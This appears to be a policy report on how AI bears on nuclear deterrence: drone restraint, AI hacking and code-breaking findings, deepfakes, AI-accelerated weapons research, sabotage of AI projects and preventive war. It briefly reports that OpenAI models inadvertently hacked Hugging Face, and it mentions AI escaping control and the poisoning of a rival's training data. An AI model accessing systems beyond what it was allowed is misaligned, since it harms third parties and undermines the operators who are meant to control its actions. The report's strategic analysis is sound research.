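In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put groups of national-security professionals through the same crisis, but told some that the enemy had shot down a drone and others that it had shot down a crewed aircraft. The players who lost a drone generally chose milder responses. Lin-Greenberg attributes this "remote-controlled restraint" to both calculation and emotion, because a lost drone is a smaller loss than a dead crew and causes less anger. He also found support in a survey experiment and historical cases.

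Real incidents mostly fit this result. When Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In December 2016, China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it within days. But leaders can show restraint even after people die. North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing all 31 on board, and President Nixon did not strike back.

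*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND Corporation study by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame set in a future crisis in which all sides had many autonomous systems. Players represented the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea. They could choose how much freedom to give their machines, and some increased it to signal resolve. The speed of these systems then led to escalation that the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, because a government that puts its own people at risk shows a stronger commitment.

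The two studies' findings can both be right, because Lin-Greenberg's players had time to discuss a loss that had already happened, whereas machines in the RAND game could act before the players had discussed anything. RAND's evidence is weaker, since it comes from one exploratory game with no comparison group playing the same crisis without autonomous systems. Neither study shows how leaders would react to drones near their own nuclear forces.

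Drones may also make leaders more willing to order dangerous missions. The expected number of times that a state retaliates over a lost aircraft is

E = n × l × r

where n is the number of missions, l is the chance of losing the aircraft on each one, and r is the chance that a loss leads to retaliation. Suppose that a crewed aircraft has a 1 per cent chance of being lost and that half of such losses lead to retaliation. In 100 missions, E is 0.5. If a drone is twice as likely to be lost but only a tenth of losses lead to retaliation, E falls to 0.2. But if commanders fly 500 missions because no pilot is at risk, it rises to 1. With these invented numbers, drones are safer only if commanders fly fewer than two and a half times as many missions.

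This calculation covers only retaliation by the drone's owner. The other state may escalate even if it never shoots a drone down. Chinese officers who find American drones circling over a missile brigade will care about what the drones can see and whether an attack will follow, and the lack of a pilot may make an attack seem more likely. In June 2025, Russia lost bombers in an attack that risked no Ukrainian pilots. The restraint that Lin-Greenberg found is therefore most useful in encounters over the open sea or a disputed border, and least useful near nuclear bases, where the lower risk to crews could tempt commanders to send more missions.

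Governments could reduce this danger by programming drones to stay out of certain areas, such as the airspace around a rival's missile bases. A pilot might enter these areas while caught up in a chase, but a drone following its program would not. However, the rival could not check the program, and jamming could cause a drone to misjudge its position and enter anyway.

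## How do AI hacking, code-breaking and fabricated media bear on nuclear forces?

A rival can also threaten a state's nuclear forces by breaking into the computers they depend on, reading their coded messages, or deceiving the people who command them. AI can help with all three, although most of the public evidence comes from civilian networks.

### Finding flaws in software

Large programs contain mistakes their programmers missed, and some of these let an outsider read data or take control of a machine. A skilled person may need weeks to find one, whereas an AI model can check huge amounts of code quickly. Governments want this ability for spying, repairing their own networks, and preparing to disrupt an opponent's command system in a war. These aims conflict, because an agency that reports a flaw in widely used software protects its own side but loses a way into everyone else's computers.

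An intruder who can read a network can often change it too. A government that finds foreign software in its command system therefore cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack.

Hackers have already reached organisations that handle nuclear weapons. In July 2025 hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads. The government said few systems were affected. In 2018 Congress's auditors reported that over five years Pentagon testers had found serious flaws in nearly all the weapon systems they tested that were still under development. There is no public record of anyone using a computer to block or forge a nuclear launch order.

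Officials expect AI to make cyberattacks more common. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a June 2026 statement from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*. Both bodies want organisations to spend more on security, so they have a reason to stress the threat.

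But the developers' own tests also point to a large increase in ability. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). OpenAI's 2025 safety framework applies that label to models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). None of this evidence concerns nuclear command systems, which are usually harder to reach than a company's servers.

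### The December 2026 cryptography findings

Cryptography keeps messages secret and shows who sent them. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that take too long to solve without the right key. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, and two other government offices said in a joint statement on 2 December 2026 that the newest AI models could solve some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, with "real implications" for cryptography.

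Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their statement (Anthropic 2026), researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so users will have to change algorithms. The companies had told the American government first. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and will move their own systems to newer algorithms by the middle of 2027.

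The companies did not name the affected algorithms. Several outside experts suspect elliptic-curve cryptography, but Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, warns in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that such clues may be inaccurate. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (December 2026) reports that the findings do not break RSA-2048, an encryption standard common in online finance.

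A mathematical weakness does not always make a code easy to break. If finding a key takes 2^128 steps, a government whose computers can perform a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. A shortcut that reduced the work to 2^100 steps would still take about 40,000 years, but one that reduced it to 2^80 would take two weeks. An intelligence agency might spend two weeks on a general's messages, while a criminal would lack the computers to try. Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence on 3 December that AI had cracked modern encryption. That may still be true if the weaknesses are too small to exploit today.

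The American government's joint statement said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer algorithms are meant to withstand future quantum computers, which could solve some problems that ordinary computers cannot. The NSA called the discoveries and quantum computing together "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, in a passage quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

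Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said it was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He expected that exploiting it would remain "the domain of national security", out of reach of criminals. Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for moving its highest-priority systems.

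The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the American standards agency. The weaknesses are also separate from research that Anthropic published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind some of those standards. Outside cryptographers judged that research interesting but not a threat to cryptography in use. In July, Anthropic had described AI-assisted attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack endangered working systems.

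No government has said whether the December findings affect NC3. The NSA's instruction applies to NC3 because American law counts networks that command military forces as national security systems. Post-quantum standards replace algorithms that let two computers agree on a secret key over an open network, and algorithms for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The weaknesses are presumably in algorithms of these kinds. Launch orders may be less exposed than other traffic, because American launch crews check them against codes that the military delivered in advance. Messages about repairs, supplies and staff travel may have weaker protection, and could reveal how many missiles are ready to fire.

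### Why a secret weakness is valuable

A government that secretly knows how to break a code can read a rival's messages for as long as the rival trusts the code. In 2020 *The Washington Post* revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than 100 governments, including India and Pakistan.

Reading a nuclear rival's messages can help an attacker find launchers or learn when a submarine will leave port. It can also calm a crisis. If intercepted orders show that a worrying missile movement is only an exercise, leaders have less reason to raise their own alert level.

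Public disclosure reduces the value of such a secret because the rival can change its codes. Even an announcement that does not name the algorithm tells the rival to hurry, and also tells its mathematicians that there is something to find. But changing codes does not protect messages that a spy agency has already copied and stored. A common rule, named after the cryptographer Michele Mosca, is that information is at risk if

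x + y > z

where x is the number of years it must stay secret, y is the number of years until its owner stops using the weak code, and z is the number of years until an opponent can break that code. If a state takes four years to change its codes and its opponent needs ten years to break the old one, anything that must stay secret for more than six years is at risk. A submarine's patrol route would be safe, but a warhead design would not. If the opponent can already break the code, z is zero and both are exposed.

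Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information could answer. If the NSA, Russia or China did know, it may have lost a source of intelligence when the weaknesses were disclosed.

The NSA is considering a rule that would give it a "first look" at significant discoveries of this kind, according to a Reuters report based on two unnamed people and carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly paused AI code-breaking research at the agency's request. An early look would give the government time to protect its own networks, but also to exploit a weakness before others repair it. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research. One of the unnamed people said that the pause had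 set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones.

### Doubt about one's own command system

In October 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 American nuclear missiles for most of an hour because of a badly installed circuit card. The failure led officials to investigate whether a hacker could cause the same loss of contact.

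A country can carry out a second strike only if its weapons survive and the launch order reaches them. Leaders who doubt their communication links might add more of them, put forces on alert, fire sooner, or let junior commanders launch without a further order, which is called predelegation. Some of these responses are much more dangerous than others. Predelegation gives more people the means to start a nuclear war by mistake, whereas an extra radio link threatens nobody.

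The rival may not share these doubts. If it has no way into the command system, it still expects retaliation, and deterrence still works. If it has a way in, it cannot threaten to use it, because the defender would then look for the flaw and close it. The defender may therefore stand firm in a crisis without knowing that its system is compromised, while the rival feels pressure to use its access before losing it. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

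In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), the wargaming expert Jacquelyn Schneider argues that the risk depends on the network's shape and on whether nuclear and conventional forces share it. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but an attacker who disables one hub can do a lot of damage. A network of many small hubs with several routes between them is harder to disable. The table shows her predictions.

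| | A few large hubs, few routes | Many small hubs, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Highest risk that a conventional war leads to nuclear use nobody planned | Highest risk of accidental nuclear use |
| Separate from conventional forces | Highest risk of a deliberate nuclear strike | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

Schneider bases these predictions on network theory, since no wartime cyberattack on NC3 is publicly known. She thinks attacks on data that leaders trust would be the most dangerous. But she notes that studies of real cyberattacks, wargames and surveys have found little sign that hacking makes crises more violent. Hacking's physical effects are often limited, and people seem to react less emotionally to it than to other uses of force. Those studies mostly concern ordinary targets, so they are weaker evidence about how a leader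 would react to losing contact with nuclear missiles.

### The *Hacking Nuclear Stability* wargame

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested how people respond to such threats. They had 580 players in 115 teams act as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. Each team faced an equally strong rival over a disputed region, in one mild crisis and one more severe one. Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned the teams to four conditions:

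- The team had a way to hack the rival's NC3, and its own NC3 was vulnerable.
- The team could hack the rival and had no vulnerability of its own.
- The team was vulnerable and could not hack the rival.
- The team had neither a way to hack the rival nor a vulnerability.

Schneider and colleagues recorded whether teams used nuclear weapons, put them on alert, predelegated launch authority, relied on automation or attacked the rival's nuclear forces. They found no immediate incentive for a vulnerable state to strike first out of fear, although many scholars had predicted one. Teams that could hack the rival posed the greater danger, because overconfidence in this ability encouraged them to attack its nuclear forces and put their own on alert. Vulnerable teams favored predelegation and automation, trusting them to solve the problem, but both make an accidental launch more likely.

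The game had about 29 teams in each condition, too few to reliably detect a modest rise in nuclear use. If three teams used nuclear weapons in one condition and six in another, the difference could well be due to chance. The two states were also equally strong, so the result may not apply to North Korea, whose 2022 nuclear law allows it to strike first if it judges that an attack on important strategic targets is coming. Some teams learned for certain that their own system had no vulnerability, which no real government can know.

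Still, the finding about overconfidence suggests that a government that acquires a powerful AI hacking tool may be more dangerous than one that fears it. Commanders should therefore be especially sceptical of promises that a cyberattack will stop all of a rival's missiles. Hacking every link for long enough is difficult, and the rival might have a route that the attacker never found.

### Fabricated media in the 2025 India-Pakistan conflict

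An opponent can also mislead leaders without hacking anything. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, someone altered a video of a 2024 press conference so that Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, seemed to admit the loss of two fighter jets. The investigative group Bellingcat found that the fake got about 700,000 views on X before users attached a warning to it, and that several Indian news outlets had reported it as real.

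Much of the false material required no AI. People shared video-game footage as air combat, and Indian television channels falsely reported a naval attack on the Pakistani port of Karachi. The most worrying rumour was that an Indian strike on Pakistan's Kirana Hills, which analysts link to nuclear weapons, had released radiation. An Indian air marshal denied that India had hit the hills, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility.

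The fakes reached millions of people and fooled journalists, but there is no public evidence that they changed a nuclear decision. The two armies' directors of military operations spoke by phone on 10 May and agreed to stop fighting, so they did not have to rely on what was circulating online.

Fabricated media can also make true information harder to believe. If leaders know that anyone can fake a general's voice, they may dismiss a real offer to stop fighting. Governments therefore need hotlines with codes or procedures that let each side confirm who is speaking.

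### Could a third party start a nuclear war?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Johnson (2021) argues that AI could help an outsider provoke a war between two nuclear powers. Cold War strategists feared that a small nuclear state might start such a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Johnson thinks AI could let weaker states, or even groups without nuclear weapons, try it by interfering with warning systems or spreading false information. He expects people who face too much information and unfamiliar technology to rely on quick intuition, which would make them easier to fool.

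His real example comes from 2016, when a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was fictitious, and nothing further happened. The case shows that a crude fake can draw a nuclear warning from a senior minister, but not that it can lead a state to move its nuclear forces.

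In September 2017, fake messages told American military families and staff in South Korea to evacuate. North Korea might have taken a real evacuation as a sign that war was coming, but the American command quickly announced that the messages were fake.

A fake could cause a nuclear war only if it reached leaders, survived their checks, provoked a military response and led someone to use nuclear weapons. If each step had a 10 per cent chance, the whole sequence would have one chance in 10,000. In a severe crisis, when leaders already expect an attack, each step might have a 30 per cent chance, which would raise the overall chance to about one in 120. These numbers are invented, but they show why the timing of a fake matters more than how many people see it. AI also makes repeated attempts easier, although each exposed fake should make governments more careful.

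Hacking a warning satellite would be a more direct way to deceive leaders, but much harder. Johnson accepts that less sophisticated groups probably couldn't do it, but predicts that AI will reduce the skill required. Models have become much better at hacking since 2021, but there is no public case of a third party using AI to create a nuclear crisis.

Disguised attacks have happened in other settings. In 2018 Russian hackers disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software built to look North Korean. Investigators later discovered the deception, but they had far more time than a leader would have after a missile warning.

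### Repair, isolation and old equipment

AI that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, teams' AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The technology industry argued in an August 2026 letter, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

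A thorough search can also reduce a government's doubts. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that an intruder is hiding in a command system. If software that detects 80 per cent of intruders finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. If better hacking tools had led officials to start from 50 per cent, the same result would lower the chance to about 17 per cent. As hacking tools improve, defensive AI therefore has to improve too if a search that finds nothing is to leave leaders as confident as before.

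NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* warns organisations to expect a flood of software updates to fix decades of neglected problems. Nuclear commands cannot install these as quickly as an office can, because a faulty update can do more harm than the flaw it fixes. In July 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A similar failure in NC3 could cut off crews without any enemy involvement, so engineers have to test each update on a copy of the system first.

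Public code-breaking can also make cryptography stronger. In July 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that it "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at code-breaking, because the world is already replacing its old algorithms. This would not hold if AI undermined all the hard mathematical problems on which cryptography depends. The December findings do not show that, since the companies say the post-quantum standards are unaffected.

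Some nuclear systems are also difficult to hack because they are isolated or old. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a nuclear communications system until 2019. Few hackers could reach such equipment over the internet or practise on a copy. But isolation is not complete protection. Around 2010, the Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose computers were not connected to the internet. Old equipment also breaks down more often, and fewer engineers know how to repair it or detect tampering.

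A military that modernises can keep some of this protection by using different kinds of equipment for different links. Suppose a launch order can travel by four routes, each with a 30 per cent chance of failing in an attack. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all four fail is less than 1 per cent. If all four use the same software, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy knows a flaw that disables it, the chance that all four fail rises to about 11 per cent. If one of the four is instead an older radio link that does not use the software, the chance falls to about 4 per cent, even if that link is no more reliable than the others.

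## Could AI-driven research upset nuclear deterrence?

Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography by using AI to do mathematical research. If AI made similar progress in physics and engineering, one government might gain better sensors, missiles and defences within a few years, while its rivals still relied on forces designed decades earlier. The current AI research in nuclear weapons laboratories is more modest, and the United States has published the most about it.

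### AI in the American weapons laboratories

The United States has three nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. On 24 November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, to connect its supercomputers and data into a single AI platform called the Genesis Mission. According to Los Alamos, the mission's director, Darío Gil, wants it to double the productivity of research and development. The mission's aims include the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile, as well as new defence materials, energy and basic science, according to Sandia Lab News.

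In February 2026 the department published 26 research challenges for Genesis. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven that focus on nuclear weapons and national security. Three deal with outside threats: detecting a nuclear attack, tracing radioactive material to its source, and noticing when it is moving where it should not. The other four concern the American arsenal. The department wants AI to search old test data (some of it on film or in handwritten notes), help run experiments, speed up safety planning at hazardous plants, and improve the handoff from warhead designers to factories. According to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026), other challenges cover materials, autonomous laboratories and manufacturing. These could also have military uses.

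Searching old data is probably stabilising, because a government that trusts its existing warheads has less reason to resume test explosions. A faster handoff to the factories could also help the United States build new warheads sooner. The National Nuclear Security Administration included "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" among the aims when it asked outsiders for ideas on Genesis. It invited AI developers and cloud companies to reply and asked how to develop and run AI on classified systems, according to ExchangeMonitor (2025).

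The first product of Genesis is Aires Tide, a test vehicle that the laboratories designed with AI and supercomputers and made partly by 3D printing. In May 2026 they dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over Utah. NNSA (2026) says it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than it would have been with traditional manufacturing. The announcement does not give the costs or dates behind these figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the saving came from AI and how much from 3D printing. A proof of concept also has to meet much lower standards than a weapon that must work after decades in storage.

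The laboratories also turn to commercial models such as OpenAI's. But in November 2025, Generous, Cook and Pruet wrote in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that there was still "little ability to use the most powerful AI models" for many important defence needs, which they blamed on a shortage of computing power and slow procurement. All three have worked at Los Alamos, so they are well placed to see the shortage, but they also have an interest in stressing it because they want the government to fund an "AI Factory for Defense Science".

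The evidence about other states is more scattered. France has an agreement with Mistral, India uses AI in missile production, and Generous and colleagues say that Chinese AI companies already work closely with China's armed forces. None of this shows what these countries' warhead designers do with AI.

### From faster research to a disarming strike

None of this work would by itself threaten another state's second strike. The larger worry is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as the most capable people, and superintelligence, which would do it far better.

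Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI model working together, each doing world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of AI development would fit into one year. A state with a small lead might then end up far ahead of its rivals.

The second step is from better AI to better weapons. Pimpale (2026) makes the most detailed case for this step in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He argues that disarming a major nuclear power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. He measures the effect with the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to offset a given amount of spending by the other. If a missile costs $1 million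 and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker has the cost advantage. That advantage shifts to the defender if AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million.

In the last step, the leading state uses its advantage on several projects at once. It would have to stop its rival from launching on warning, find and destroy submarines and mobile launchers, destroy silos, and intercept any surviving missiles. Pimpale suggests it could do this with large numbers of radar satellites, underwater drones and orbital interceptors. He adds that more accurate weapons with smaller warheads might reduce expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which could weaken leaders' moral reluctance to attack.

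Hendrycks and colleagues call the result a "strategic monopoly", in which one state could impose its will on all the others. They distinguish this from dominance that leaves nuclear deterrence intact, such as the ability to shut down a rival's power grid by hacking.

### How fast is research speeding up?

The evidence that AI speeds up research is strongest for work that scientists can do entirely on computers. Generous and colleagues compare several advances with the earlier pace of progress. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, researchers would not have matched AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, until the 2070s. Another AI system identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials, which would have taken roughly 160 years with older methods that found about 2,500 a year. But these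 materials are mostly computer predictions, and researchers would still have to make and test a material before using it in a missile.

These examples date from about 2023 or earlier. Since then, AI coding agents have become crucial to building AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think this is arguably an early stage of AI speeding up its own development. But wide use of coding agents does not show how much faster AI research has become, let alone that it is close to ten times faster.

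Generous and colleagues also explain why AI should speed up some fields much more than others. They estimate that half a dozen mathematicians might spend a year and $1 million on one promising idea for breaking a code, whereas AI agents can produce and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At less than a dollar each, the agents' ideas would be worth trying even if they were a million times less likely to work. This approach requires a cheap way to check the answers. A computer can quickly check many attacks on a code, so codebreaking should be one of the faster fields. The discoveries of December 2026 fit that prediction well.

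Generous and colleagues put new methods of identifying undersea vehicles in the same category. That is less convincing, because a program that recognises submarines in old recordings may still fail at sea when the crew is trying to hide.

### Would cheaper research make weapons ten times cheaper?

Pimpale supports his cost forecast with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent, and production the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of today's. To cut total costs to a tenth, the companies would also have to cut production costs by about 70 to 80 per cent.

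Pimpale expects some of those savings because suppliers' prices also include a lot of engineering and paperwork. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Such savings may be possible for specialised electronics, but they seem less likely for fuel, metal and the work of assembling thousands of satellites.

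Speed has a similar limit. The time needed to field a new weapon is roughly

T = R / s + B

where R is the years of research and design, s is how many times faster AI makes them, and B is the years needed to test, build and deploy the weapon. If R is 6 and B is 8, the project takes 14 years without AI. A tenfold increase in research speed reduces that to 8.6 years, and even instant research would leave 8. If AI and 3D printing also shortened the testing and building sevenfold, as the NNSA reports for Aires Tide as a whole, the project would take less than two years. One small test vehicle is weak evidence for savings on that scale in shipyards or satellite factories.

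Long building times hurt the defender too. According to Generous and colleagues, construction of the first American Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI gives a rival a new way to find submarines in 2035, the navy cannot redesign its fleet by 2036. Generous and colleagues recommend preparing a wider range of ways to retaliate, though they admit this could start a destabilising arms race.

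### What can the defender do?

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, make the most thorough case that deterrence will survive. They presented it in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article on whether AI could end mutual assured destruction, and explained it at length on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They stress that a defender does not need AI as good as the attacker's, because it can hang netting over roads, build decoys, drive its launchers faster or play recordings of a submarine under water. The table applies their reasoning to four possible advances.

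| Advance | What the leading state still has to do | Would the rival notice? | Possible replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better analysis of existing intelligence | Install the software and check its results | Perhaps not | Netting, decoys, more movement |
| Submarine detection | Deploy sensors and drones across the oceans | Probably | Jamming, false sounds, protected home waters |
| Missile defence | Build and launch many interceptors | Yes | Decoys, manoeuvring missiles, other ways of delivering a warhead |
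| Hacking the command system | Get into the networks and stay there unseen | Only if it finds the intruder | Repairs, separate networks, orders prepared in advance |

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI gives one state new advantages faster than its rivals can adapt. A simple way to estimate how long a rival would be exposed is

W = n + a − d

where d is the time the leading state needs to deploy its advance, n is the time before the rival notices, and a is the time the rival needs to respond. Suppose a satellite network takes eight years to deploy, and the rival notices after one year and needs five to respond. W is minus two, so the rival is ready two years early. But if the leading state installs new intelligence software in six months, and the rival notices after two years and needs one more to respond, it is exposed for two and a half years.

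In the short term, software that makes better use of existing data is more worrying than a huge new weapons programme, because the leading state would not have to build or launch anything that a rival's satellites could photograph. Physical limits would still make submarines hard to find, and the state would still need to find nearly every launcher at once.

Superintelligence might overcome some of these limits in ways nobody can now foresee. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects some countermeasures to defeat even superintelligence. They also cite the view that guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans would defeat them. That is a reason for humility, but it gives governments no estimate to plan with. The known obstacles are better evidence until someone shows a way around them.

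### Would a leader trust the plan?

Even if the system worked, a president would have to trust it enough to risk the country's cities. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The adviser would also have to be certain that the AI had identified every decoy, and nobody could test the whole attack in advance. If the plan came from a system much more intelligent than its users, they might not be able to follow its reasoning.

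Leaders have other reasons to hold back. For four years, only the United States had nuclear weapons, but it did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union, partly because American leaders doubted that the public would accept a surprise attack. Technological superiority also doesn't always produce political control. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they can rarely make it give way on matters it cares about.

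Some strategists would accept less than a perfect strike. American policy has long treated losing 20 cities as much worse than losing two. Many academics, however, think it makes little difference whether an attacker destroys 90 per cent of a large arsenal or none of it, because the rest could still devastate the attacker's country. AI that greatly improved an attack without perfecting it would matter much more on the American view.

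Pimpale expects that a state able to disarm its rivals could also win concessions just by threatening to do so. But a rival that doubted the threat might refuse, and the leading state would then have to back down or risk attacking.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that any state bidding for AI dominance must expect rivals to sabotage its effort before it achieves a breakthrough, and that this threat will deter the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

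Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly severe steps a state could take against a rival's AI project. It would start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly attack the project's computers or power supply with cyber weapons, bomb its data centres, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. The researchers think the rival could not prevent all of this. Burying a data centre might take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in.

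To keep such attacks from causing a wider war, they recommend building data centres far from cities, agreeing on what each step of the escalation ladder means, and letting rivals inspect large projects. AI inspectors might check a project's code and report only whether it followed the rules, so rivals would learn no secrets.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a weakness, however. A state that retaliates after a nuclear attack has little doubt about what has happened, but it would have to sabotage a rival's AI before anyone could be sure that the AI would become dangerous. Pimpale argues that sabotage works only if it comes early, because a state far enough ahead has already trained the AI it needs. A government could therefore act too early against a harmless project or too late against a dangerous one.

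Cyber sabotage might also only delay a rival's AI programme. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate one. Bombing would be more reliable, but it would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear-armed state. The risk would be greater still if the same data centres ran models for the rival's armed forces, since an attack meant to stop AI research could look like the start of a war.

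### Preventive war

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered a preventive attack to cripple China's nuclear programme but decided against it, although China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

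Rendall and colleagues see reasons for and against thinking that a government would risk nuclear war over a rival's AI research. Many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States taking that risk over research that appears harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes the danger worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

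Much depends on how sure a government is that its rival will gain control. In a very simple calculation, an attack makes sense only if

p × k × L > w × N

where p is the chance that the rival will come to dominate it, k is the chance that an attack prevents this, L is the harm of being dominated, w is the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, and N is the harm of that war. Suppose that leaders consider domination half as bad as nuclear war and give an attack an even chance of working. If they put p at 10 per cent, they should attack only if the risk of nuclear war is below 2.5 per cent. If they put p at 80 per cent, they might accept a risk of up to 20 per cent. Leaders may not calculate this way, but the example shows why clear evidence of a runaway lead would be so dangerous.

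The leading state could try to lower p by promising not to exploit its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might make such a promise believable. It concludes that this would be very hard if rivals were confident that the United States would gain a decisive lead and use it against them. If rivals were unsure, which the paper considers more realistic, the task would be easier because modest reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking. A leading state would also have a reason to sign a treaty limiting its advantage if the treaty made an attack on its data centres less likely, which partly answers Pimpale's objection that it has no incentive to do so.

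### Does the size of the danger slow the race?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that fear of losing control of AI does not restrain governments the way fear of nuclear war does. If one state's AI escapes control, all states suffer, including any that waited to deploy their own. Because waiting does not protect a state from its rival's mistake, the shared disaster does not affect its decision about when to deploy. The state then races even when it expects the result to be bad.

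Tan reaches this result by assuming that the winner takes nearly everything and that the race is already under way. He discusses an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which covers the period before a race begins. In that model, cooperation can be stable if the expected harm from losing control is greater than the advantage of coming first.

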